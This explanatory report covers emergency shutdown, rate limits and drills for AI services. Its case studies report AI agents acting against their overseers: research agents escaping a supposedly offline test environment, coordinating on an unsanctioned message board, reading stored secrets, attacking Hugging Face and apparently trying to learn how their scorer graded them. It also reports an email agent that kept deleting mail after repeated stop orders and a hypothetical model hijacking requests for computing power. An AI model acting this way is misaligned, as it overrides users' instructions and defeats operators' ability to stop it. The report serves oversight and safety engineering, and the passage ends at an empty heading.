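# Testing the emergency shutdown and rate limits of deployed AI services

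## What are kill switches and rate limits in an AI service?

A kill switch in an artificial intelligence (AI) service is a control that quickly stops the service, or a chosen part of it, without a new software release. A rate limit is a cap on the requests, tokens, actions or spending that the service allows per unit of time. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Companies that host AI models and sell online access to them routinely use rate limits, mostly to share computing capacity and limit costs. In an emergency, operators can also lower these caps for one customer or for everyone to slow the service without stopping it, which engineers call throttling.

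Kill switches and rate limits both predate AI. Factory machines have stop buttons, and web companies switch off parts of their sites under heavy load. AI services take most of their emergency controls from ordinary web software. Unlike that software, however, an AI service runs a model whose dangerous uses may be discovered only after release, and which may be partway through an action when the operator wants it to stop.

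### One request, and the places to stop it

In a simplified, invented example, an online shop has built a support assistant on a language model that another company hosts. When a shopper asks where a parcel is, the shop's software sends the question to the model provider.

The question arrives at a gateway, the entry point for all traffic. Operators can close it completely, or refuse traffic from one country or for one model. The account check then matches the shop's access key (in effect a password for programs) to an account. Operators can suspend that account, which stops only this shop. Next, a rate limiter compares the shop's recent use with its cap and passes the question on, delays it or refuses it. Engineers can count use in several ways, which behave differently in a sudden burst of requests.

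Accepted questions go to the model servers, the machines that hold the model in memory and run it to compute answers (called inference). At this stage, operators can send traffic to an older version of the model or shut the machines down.

To find the parcel, the model needs the shop's delivery database. A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to look up the parcel. The harness connects the model to tools, files and accounts and carries out its actions. An AI model that uses such tools over many steps to pursue a task is called an agent, and stopping one raises further problems. Operators can remove a single tool from the harness or cancel the credentials it uses to log in. The answer then goes back to the shopper, and a filter can still block it on the way.

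Which work a shutdown stops depends on where in the service the operator intervenes. Closing the gateway blocks new requests but doesn't stop in-flight work, meaning the requests, tool calls and queued jobs that the service accepted before the stop command. If the assistant queued a refund at 10:00 and the operator closes the gateway at 10:01, the refund still goes out.

### From slower to off

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early account of the full range of measures for AI models in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They assumed that tests before release will miss some dangers, partly because users and other developers keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, and they asked what its developer can still do. They listed five kinds of measures: restrictions on users, limits on access frequency, restrictions on capabilities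 or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. Some of these were already in use. OpenAI, for instance, had blocked access from Italy and had taken a text classifier offline because of its low accuracy.

| Measure | What the operator does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Lowers the cap on prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Everything, more slowly |
| Disable one capability | Turns off web browsing or customers' own further training of the model, or filters one kind of output | The model's other functions |
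| Suspend an account | Blocks one user or group | Service for everyone else |
| Return to an earlier model | Sends traffic to a previous version | The service, with different and often weaker answers |
| Stop all inference | Withdraws the model or cuts power to its machines | Nothing that the operator hosts on that model |

The order is only rough, because the number of customers a control affects matters as much as how strictly it limits each one. Suspending one account is severe for its owner but barely affects the service, while throttling everyone can break thousands of applications. Operators can also block everyone except customers on an approved list, called an allowlist.

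In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an ordinary rate limit also acts as a safety control. A company raises its hourly cap on prompts. The old cap was not set with agents in mind, but it had held back home-made agents, which ran out of prompts several minutes into each hour. Under the new cap, these agents become useful, spread widely, and end up in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers on an allowlist.

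O'Brien and colleagues discuss returning to an earlier model as a form of fallback, not as one of the five compartments. Fallback is what users and dependent systems get during a stop, which can be an older model, a fixed rule or a human. In one of their examples, someone uses the model to design a new pathogen. Safety-critical customers keep the current model, and everyone else drops to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem. This helps only if the older model lacks the fault, so they also allow for withdrawing earlier versions when the developer cannot tell whether those versions share it.

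Companies have more reason to avoid a full shutdown than any other measure. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before much other software depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate longer to shut down a model that customers have built into emergency services or the power sector. A good fallback reduces the disruption but doesn't always eliminate it. For example, if the substitute accepts only shorter inputs, prompts that exceed its limit will fail.

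*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which draws on their work, repeats the range and adds that the measures need thresholds for using them, along with continuous logging and monitoring.

### The stop path, link by link

The stop path is everything that must work for a stop to happen: detection, decision, authority, command, spread to every machine, confirmation and recovery. *Deployment corrections* illustrates the early steps with another hypothetical case. At one in the morning, a model with internet access starts hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power for a task. About 15% of requests return answers unrelated to the question, and the share climbs to about 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once 3% of responses count as unsatisfactory.

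Detection is slow here even though the threshold is low, because only about a tenth of the stray answers reach a person who can mark them. At a 15% fault rate, the marks therefore cover at most 1.5% of all responses. If the limit refers to all responses, the stray answers alone trip it only if the fault rate doubles and every user who sees one marks it.

The security team on duty does not work out what is happening until five o'clock. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further authorisation. The automatic limit did not apply to customers on the allowlist, who have been getting stray answers the whole time.

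O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line pause production, but they do not recommend how a company should divide the authority to stop. Industrial machinery follows a similar rule, and the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen's guide *stop and emergency stop function* describes an emergency stop that one person sets off by hand. Giving more people this authority leads to more false alarms, while restricting it causes delay as someone finds the right executive. An automatic circuit breaker is software that monitors a measurement, such as the error rate or spending on tokens, and cuts the flow without a human decision when that measurement passes a set value. The 2023 paper favours automatic triggers where people would be too slow, and manual ones for trouble that nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds.

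Web engineers often implement the shutdown command as a feature flag, a named setting that a running program checks before running a piece of code. When operators change the setting, the program takes the other branch. According to Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, most flags are temporary, but systems commonly keep a few long-lived kill switches. One online retailer he advised could turn off many non-critical features of its purchasing pages just before a product launch. A program can also decide separately for each request, so operators can stop a feature for one group of users and leave it on for the rest.

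The new setting then has to reach every machine. If each machine checks for it once a minute, some will keep running for most of a minute after the command. A guide to AI kill switches from the trade publication TechTarget therefore recommends sending the command to the machines immediately instead of waiting for them to check.

However, a network fault can prevent a machine from getting the setting. A broken control can fail open, which lets traffic through, or fail closed, which blocks it. If each machine keeps the last setting it received, a machine that last read "on" stays on during the fault because the stop command can't reach it. The switch has then failed open, quite possibly without anyone having chosen that. TechTarget advises that an agent that loses contact with its controls should instead drop into a locked or limited mode. Factory stop buttons usually work this way too, since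 current always flows through the button's closed contact and a broken wire stops the machine.

If a control fails closed, a fault in it takes down a healthy service, so failing open may well be the better choice for a rate limiter that only shares out capacity. Failing open defeats the purpose of a rate limiter that holds back a dangerous use.

Confirming a shutdown requires evidence that the work has stopped, both from the machines and from the systems their tools act on. A dashboard light triggered by the shutdown button shows only that someone pressed it. The shutdown path also includes recovery, because operators who fear a messy restart will delay the stop. O'Brien and colleagues call for a set process for authorising a return to service, and for contracts that exempt emergencies from uptime promises, so that developers don't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

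The time to stop covers the whole path from the first sign of trouble to the last unwanted effect. In a hypothetical incident, strange answers begin at 14:00, an alarm reaches a person at 14:12, the shutdown command goes out at 14:25, the last server stops taking requests at 14:27, and the last queued email leaves at 14:40. The time to stop is 40 minutes, 15 of them after the command. If the company reported only the two minutes between the command and the last server stopping, the figure would be accurate for the switch but would omit the other 38 minutes of the incident.

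### Immediate and controlled stops

Those last 13 minutes of queued email raise the question of how abruptly to stop. Machine builders have formal categories for this. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, devotes a clause to them, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* restates them from the European edition. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped under control, then cuts it. Category 2 also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on.

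Another manufacturer's summary, wenglor's *Stop Category*, permits categories 0 and 1 in the event of danger but not category 2. Practice varies between the two. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design based on the equivalent American standard, treats an emergency stop as category 1, while Kollmorgen gives a wiring example for a category 0 emergency stop.

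AI kill switches have no overarching design standard, according to TechTarget, but the distinction between stop categories carries over fairly well. Killing the server processes and revoking every credential corresponds to category 0. A category 1 stop would refuse new requests, let work in progress finish or undo it, and only then cut access. TechTarget's "session quarantine", which suspends a troublesome task without crashing the agent, looks more like category 2. Work can resume where it left off, but the suspended program may still hold valid credentials. Machine builders do not accept category 2 where someone could get hurt, for roughly the same reason.

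Whether an immediate stop or a short controlled one is safer depends on what the program is doing. Cutting off a chatbot mid-sentence does very little harm, but cutting off a program halfway through a bank transfer may leave the money in neither account. A controlled stop is better in that case, provided the program can still be trusted to finish the transfer.

### Who holds which switch

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or a company's own head of IT gets to shut off AI embedded in the company's software. In the shop example, the model provider and the shop can each shut off different things. The provider can suspend the shop's account or withdraw the model from everyone, but it cannot cancel the password to the shop's delivery database and may not know that the database exists. The shop can cancel that password, take the assistant off its website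 or switch to another provider's model, but it cannot stop the provider from serving other customers.

So neither party can stop everything alone, and a stop by one may surprise the other. If the provider withdraws the model at night, the shop finds out from its customers unless the two have agreed on a warning and a fallback. The advice that IT Brew collected for businesses therefore focuses on controls they can run themselves. These include giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, sending its tool calls through a gateway that the business controls, and issuing credentials that expire, so that access ends even if nobody acts.

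Other parties may also hold kill switches. Cloud companies own most of the machines that run large models, and O'Brien and colleagues count them as another point where someone could enforce a shutdown. If a business partner has its own copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer needs a contract that requires the partner to stop running it too.

Once the weights are public, no such contract helps, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it without going through the developer's gateway. *Deployment corrections* excludes openly released models from its scope for this reason. Developers lose control in the same way if someone steals the weights of a closed model. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal AI switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet.

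### Faults that stay hidden

Operators rarely use the controls at the severe end of this range, so faults in them are hard to notice. Customers complain within minutes when a model server breaks, but the service keeps running normally when a kill switch does. A switch can break because an engineer forgets to connect a new group of servers to the flag, the only person with permission to use it changes jobs, or a password expires.

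Rate limits are a partial exception, since heavy users hit the ordinary caps every day and a broken cap soon shows up in the bills. But everyday use does not test the emergency setting. A limiter that has always allowed a customer 1,000 requests a minute may never have had to cut that limit suddenly to ten.

arc42's *feature toggles*, an entry in a software-quality reference, also warns that old flags pile up and multiply the paths that the code can take. Ten independent on-off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and probably nobody has tried the one in effect during an emergency. Removing old flags is risky too, because a search for flags that nobody has changed in months will also return the kill switch. Flagsmith's *What Is a Kill Switch in Software* mentions teams who discover during an incident that their switch does not work as they had thought. Flagsmith sells flag software and gives no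 count of such teams, but the problem is plausible.

Safety engineers use the term "probability of failure on demand" for the chance that a standby control does not work when someone needs it. If a switch would fail one time in twenty, that probability is 5%. Operators can learn about it from real emergencies or from drills, which are planned exercises in which people operate the real stop path and measure the result. A year of trouble-free service in which nobody uses the switch doesn't reveal it.

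## What happened when emergency controls were needed?

Five emergencies between 2012 and 2026 have published first-hand accounts detailed enough for outsiders to follow each step of the stop path. These cases show how emergency controls fail but not how often, because all five drew attention by going wrong or by affecting a great many people, and organisations rarely publish accounts of controls that worked. Estimating a failure rate would take a systematic count, such as the study of stops in 1,213 AI incidents.

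Some of the cases also involved systems very different from a deployed AI service. Knight Capital's trading router and Cloudflare's web filter were ordinary software. The agent that deleted a user's email was one person's own installation, and OpenAI was testing research models with reduced safeguards when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Only Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 took a commercial AI model away from all its customers.

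### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software traded shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

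The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched the function on again, it would send orders endlessly.

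Knight switched Power Peg on by accident seven years later. The firm's engineers had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July they installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

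When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the reused flag started Power Peg on the eighth. The router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

Knight had several chances to detect the problem. From 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display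 the limits, raised no automatic alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

Deciding when to stop was the bigger weakness, though. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. So they tried to diagnose the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

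Knight's staff multiplied the damage by going back to the previous version, which is a sensible first move in most software emergencies. They had not yet found the fault, so they couldn't tell whether the old version was safer. Disconnecting the router would have worked even before they found the fault.

The SEC lists some simple checks that could have caught the fault, including a second look at the installation and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Knight also had a chance to notice that it lacked a stop procedure when it reviewed its controls in 2011 to comply with a new SEC rule. But it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, and it concluded that it complied with the rule.

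Testing existing switches can't reveal that one is missing. A drill that began with "the router is sending wrong orders, stop it" would very probably have revealed that the router had no switch, because somebody would have had to ask how to stop it. The firm was already familiar with the idea, since one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

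A drill also cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with test data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes. Knight limited the quoting system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

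### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Unlike Knight, which lacked a kill switch where it needed one, Cloudflare had a kill switch, but using it caused an outage. Its servers stand between websites and their visitors and filter the traffic for attacks. Cloudflare (2025) described the failure in a postmortem dated the day of the outage.

Its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The protection required the servers to hold up to 1 megabyte of each incoming request in memory for inspection, instead of 128 kilobytes. While rolling out this change gradually, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing filter rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off with the kill switch for rules.

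Most filter rules block a request, log it or skip it. The testing tool depended on an "execute" rule, which instead runs another set of rules. Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but never on this type of rule. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but a later part of the program crashed when it tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist. Visitors to the affected websites got an error page.

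Cloudflare's change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached its whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was restored at 09:12. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. These customers were on an older version of its software and used a particular set of ready-made rules.

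Most of the emergency stop process worked. The staff had the authority to act, followed a written procedure and got their command to every machine within about a minute. Detection took three minutes. The only failure was that the command shut down far more than the testing tool. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary on the postmortem, discusses this under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

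The fault had been in the code for many years, and one earlier test of the kill switch on an "execute" rule, on a single test machine with the older software, should have been enough to trigger it. Previous uses of the switch had succeeded without revealing the fault because they involved other types of rule. A record that a kill switch has worked ten times is therefore much less useful if it omits what the switch was turning off.

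Cloudflare could also have turned the tool off more slowly. Its kill switch uses a configuration system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds, without testing them on a few machines first. That speed helps in an emergency, but it also spreads mistakes quickly, as happened with a faulty policy change at Google Cloud in June 2025. The speed was unnecessary here because the tool was doing no harm. Trying the switch on a handful of servers for ten minutes would probably have limited the outage to those servers.

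Cloudflare already knew about this weakness because another change had spread across its entire network on 18 November and caused a longer outage. In response, the company had planned safeguards, including gradual rollout and health checks for configuration changes, but had not finished introducing them. It is also changing critical software to fail open when a settings file is corrupt, and it expects to let customers of some services choose whether those services fail open or closed.

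### The agent that kept deleting email, February 2026

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. According to Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, she used a Mac mini to run OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer. She asked the agent to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting messages.

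Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of her conversation with the agent on his blog. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

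It is less clear how much she lost. Goldman reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete" her emails. One command in the screenshot targeted everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep, so "entire" may be too strong.

Two safeguards failed here, probably for different reasons. The first was the instruction to wait for approval. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness shortens the earlier history, a step called compaction. Yue says her instruction was lost in this step. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which never triggered compaction, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger it.

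The second safeguard was the stop message, and nobody has published an explanation of why it failed. The harness may have treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation for the model to read, or kept them waiting while other work ran. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) make the first explanation more plausible. A test version numbered 24 February, the day after her post, added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and other phrases to the list that the harness itself treats as orders to stop.

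Two of Yue's messages match these phrases word for word, apart from capital letters. The notes do not mention her, so the match could be a coincidence. The harness still requires a stop phrase to stand alone. Her 6:02 message, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases the notes spell out. A panicked user can't be expected to remember which wordings count.

A drill for this would take a few minutes. The user gives the agent a long, harmless job, such as listing thousands of files, and tries to stop it from the phone halfway through. This drill would very likely have exposed the broken command. Exposing the lost instruction as well would require a job long enough to trigger compaction.

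Yue's last resort, killing the processes, did work. This was a category 0 stop, which doesn't depend on the model processing or following an instruction. But she could do it only because she was close enough to run to the computer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The tests ran on internal systems that were supposed to have no internet access, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards.

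Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automatic scorer would grade their tasks.

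The history of the response comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the ExploitGym tests; on-call staff advise that the tests need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal server; responders find that agents had taken control of it and take it offline |
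| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises a new alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and blocks ExploitGym entirely |
| 23 July | Staff have reported all work with this family of research models shut down |
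| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the main research model |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed |

Detection was the slowest step. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack nine days after an agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. By then the attack had been over for a week, though no one at OpenAI had deliberately stopped it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

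*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role partly through the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, but Hugging Face had already revoked them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems, the same incident OpenAI was investigating.

Faster detection alone might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had earlier warnings and did not stop the tests, which is the main criticism in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June the responders correctly traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised against stopping. The failure was in the decision to continue, which may have looked reasonable at the time because a test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that resembles hacking.

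The recovery also failed. On 5 July the responders shut down the server that the agents had taken over. They rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or did not appreciate its importance, although another team at the company had seen some of this activity in May.

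Responders began to stop the tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, the agents gained further control of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. One agent solved its exercise at 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the tests.

The last problem was confirming the shutdown. Six days after staff had reported every workload shut down, they found another version of the model still running. It handled little traffic, which may be why they overlooked it. To confirm that it has stopped a model everywhere, a company needs a complete list of the running copies.

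A drill could have exposed several of these weaknesses. If someone had sent the on-call staff a realistic alert in spring and asked them to stop every ExploitGym run, the exercise would have shown who was entitled to decide, how long the command took and whether any copies kept running. It would not have shown that the monitoring was missing the agents' behaviour, because the staff would have received the alert whether or not the monitoring worked. To test detection, the organisers would have to plant suspicious behaviour and see whether it triggered an alarm.

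The evidence about OpenAI's response is weaker than the evidence about the attack. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, and they did not check the claims in the company's report. The timeline from 19 July onwards therefore relies on OpenAI's own account, supported by outside advisers it engaged, though much of that account is unflattering enough to be credible.

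### OpenAI's revised response procedure

OpenAI has since changed both its monitoring and its rule for deciding whether to end an experiment. Automatic monitors now examine the models' written reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. The company is extending this monitoring and aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. When a monitor flags something worrying, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment.

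Under a separate rule, responders have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both targets are met, a pause should come at most about an hour after the monitor flags the behaviour, plus however long the command takes to work. On 19 July, the time from flag to pause was more than five hours.

Under the new rule, tests continue after an alarm only if someone can show that the alarm is false. In June they continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop them. The change should help most when staff are unsure. It would help less with a repeat of 27 June, when staff attributed the activity to a hacking test. If responders accept that kind of explanation as proof of a false alarm, they will reach the same decision under the new rule. A good drill would include real misbehaviour that appears to have an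 innocent cause.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI missed the incident at the time and made this judgement knowing what had happened. A monitor that detects the behaviour seen in July may not detect a different kind in future. A page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the tests. The published report gives no results from a drill of the whole procedure.

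In August, OpenAI was also still developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, and another to end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond. It had not yet settled who should have the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. In September it announced a much broader pause, which covered all tool use by its most capable models. By then, lawmakers had begun proposing bills in response to the July incident.

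### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

The stop at Anthropic began with a US government directive under export control rules, which the company received on Friday 12 June 2026 at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, writes that the order came from the Department of Commerce.

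The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). It complied, but disputed that this justified a recall. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known software flaws, and Anthropic argued that other public models could find them too. A shutdown procedure may have to work on orders from outside the company, even when the company thinks the order is a mistake.

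CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic could shut off access for everyone but had no way to cut off only one group of users, so American customers lost a service that the order had allowed them to keep. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time.

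The same day, Anthropic announced that it was removing access. In its statement, it did not specify when the last customer lost access or what happened to requests that were already running, so outsiders can't calculate how long the shutdown took. The company had reason to move fast, but the shutdown could have taken twenty minutes or several hours.

Customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. The statement does not name a replacement or mention any automatic rerouting of requests. A business that had built Fable 5 into its software would therefore have needed another model set up in advance, or someone available on a Friday evening to switch models.

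Anthropic could have discovered the missing control earlier through an exercise that didn't touch the live service. Its staff could have listed the groups that a government, court or security team might order them to cut off, such as one country, one customer or all users under 18, and asked how quickly they could cut off each one. They would have seen at once that they couldn't cut off users by nationality. They might still have decided not to build that control, since checking the nationality of everyone who uses a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people would be expensive and intrusive. But the company would have known beforehand that an order to cut off users by nationality would mean a shutdown for everyone, and could have warned its customers and the government.

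The models stayed off until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic restored access through its own products on 1 July, which is why McCann counts 19 days. Customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services got access back later.

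## What does a meaningful test of a shutdown path look like?

A shutdown test is meaningful if it can fail for the same reasons as a real shutdown. The five emergencies involved faults in different places, so they called for different tests. A discussion in a meeting room could have revealed Knight Capital's missing switch, but probably not the copy of a research model that OpenAI overlooked.

### From document review to unannounced drill

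The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) separates tests of equipment from exercises for people. A test measures whether a system works, in conditions as close as possible to normal operation and ideally on the equipment in daily use. One of the guide's examples is cutting the power to a system. An exercise simulates an emergency outside the real operating environment to find out whether a plan is sound. In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do in a scenario. In a functional exercise, they carry out their duties in a simulated environment.

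A test can show that the switch works for an engineer who is ready to press it, and an exercise can show that the person on call would decide to press it. But neither shows that this person can log in at three in the morning, find the switch and stop the service. A drill tests this because the people who would respond to an emergency operate the real controls.

Google came to a similar view through its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT), which began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of the programme in Communications of the ACM, argues that testing systems separately from business processes is unrealistic because a working system is of little use without the right people.

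| Kind of test | What people do | Faults it can find | Faults it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Compare the plan with current lists of servers, staff and permissions | No switch, no named decision-maker, old phone numbers | Anything the documents describe wrongly |
| Tabletop discussion | Talk through a scenario | Disputes over authority, no way to stop just one group of users | Broken software, expired passwords |
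| Component test | Operate one part, such as the flag on one server | A switch that crashes the program or does nothing | Slow decisions, servers the command doesn't reach |
| Rehearsal on a copy | Carry out the whole stop on a duplicate of the service | Unclear instructions, steps in the wrong order, a messy restart | Differences between the copy and the live service |
| Stop of a small share of live traffic | Stop a few servers or customers | Wrong permissions on the live system, a fallback that fails real users | Faults on the other servers or under full load |
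| Full live drill | Stop the whole service | Forgotten copies, an overloaded fallback | Slow reactions, because everyone is ready |
| Unannounced drill | Stop part or all of the service without warning the responders | Missed pages, unreachable staff, hesitation | Poor monitoring, if the organisers supply the alarm |

The tests that take the least effort should come first, because a document review can show that a switch is missing before anyone wakes an engineer to operate it. A service that passes the test in one row of the table still needs the tests in the rows below it.

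The exercises that AI companies have publicly described are mostly discussions. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, focusing largely on the political reaction. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which resembles a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment. Either company may also run live drills, which it would have little reason to publicise.

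An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows what a discussion can miss. The company had published its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity a month earlier. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the training run did not stop automatically as staff expected, and they were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

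In a tabletop discussion, participants would probably have assumed the automatic stop worked. A component test with planted misbehaviour could have shown that it didn't. A drill with the automatic stop disabled would have tested whether the reviewer knew to step in.

### What Netflix's experiments add

Engineers at Netflix routinely tested on the live system, which they call production. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by members of the company's traffic and chaos team, defines the practice as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production. An internal service called Chaos Monkey terminates randomly chosen virtual machines that are running live services. In larger exercises called Chaos Kong, the team simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. The team also runs failure injection tests, which make requests between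 Netflix's services fail, to check whether the rest of the system keeps working.

Netflix later automated much of this work. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that generates experiments and runs them on the live system. The reason for doing so is that it is hard to know whether timeouts, retries and fallbacks will work until some part of the system goes wrong, and this applies equally to kill switches.

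However, Netflix's experiments test whether a service keeps running, while a shutdown drill tests whether it stops. These aims can conflict, because software that automatically replaces failed machines may treat a shutdown as a failure and start new copies of the model within minutes. The better a company has prepared for accidental failures, the more likely this becomes. The drill's organisers should therefore keep watching after everything has stopped, for at least as long as the replacement software takes to act.

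### Preparing the drill

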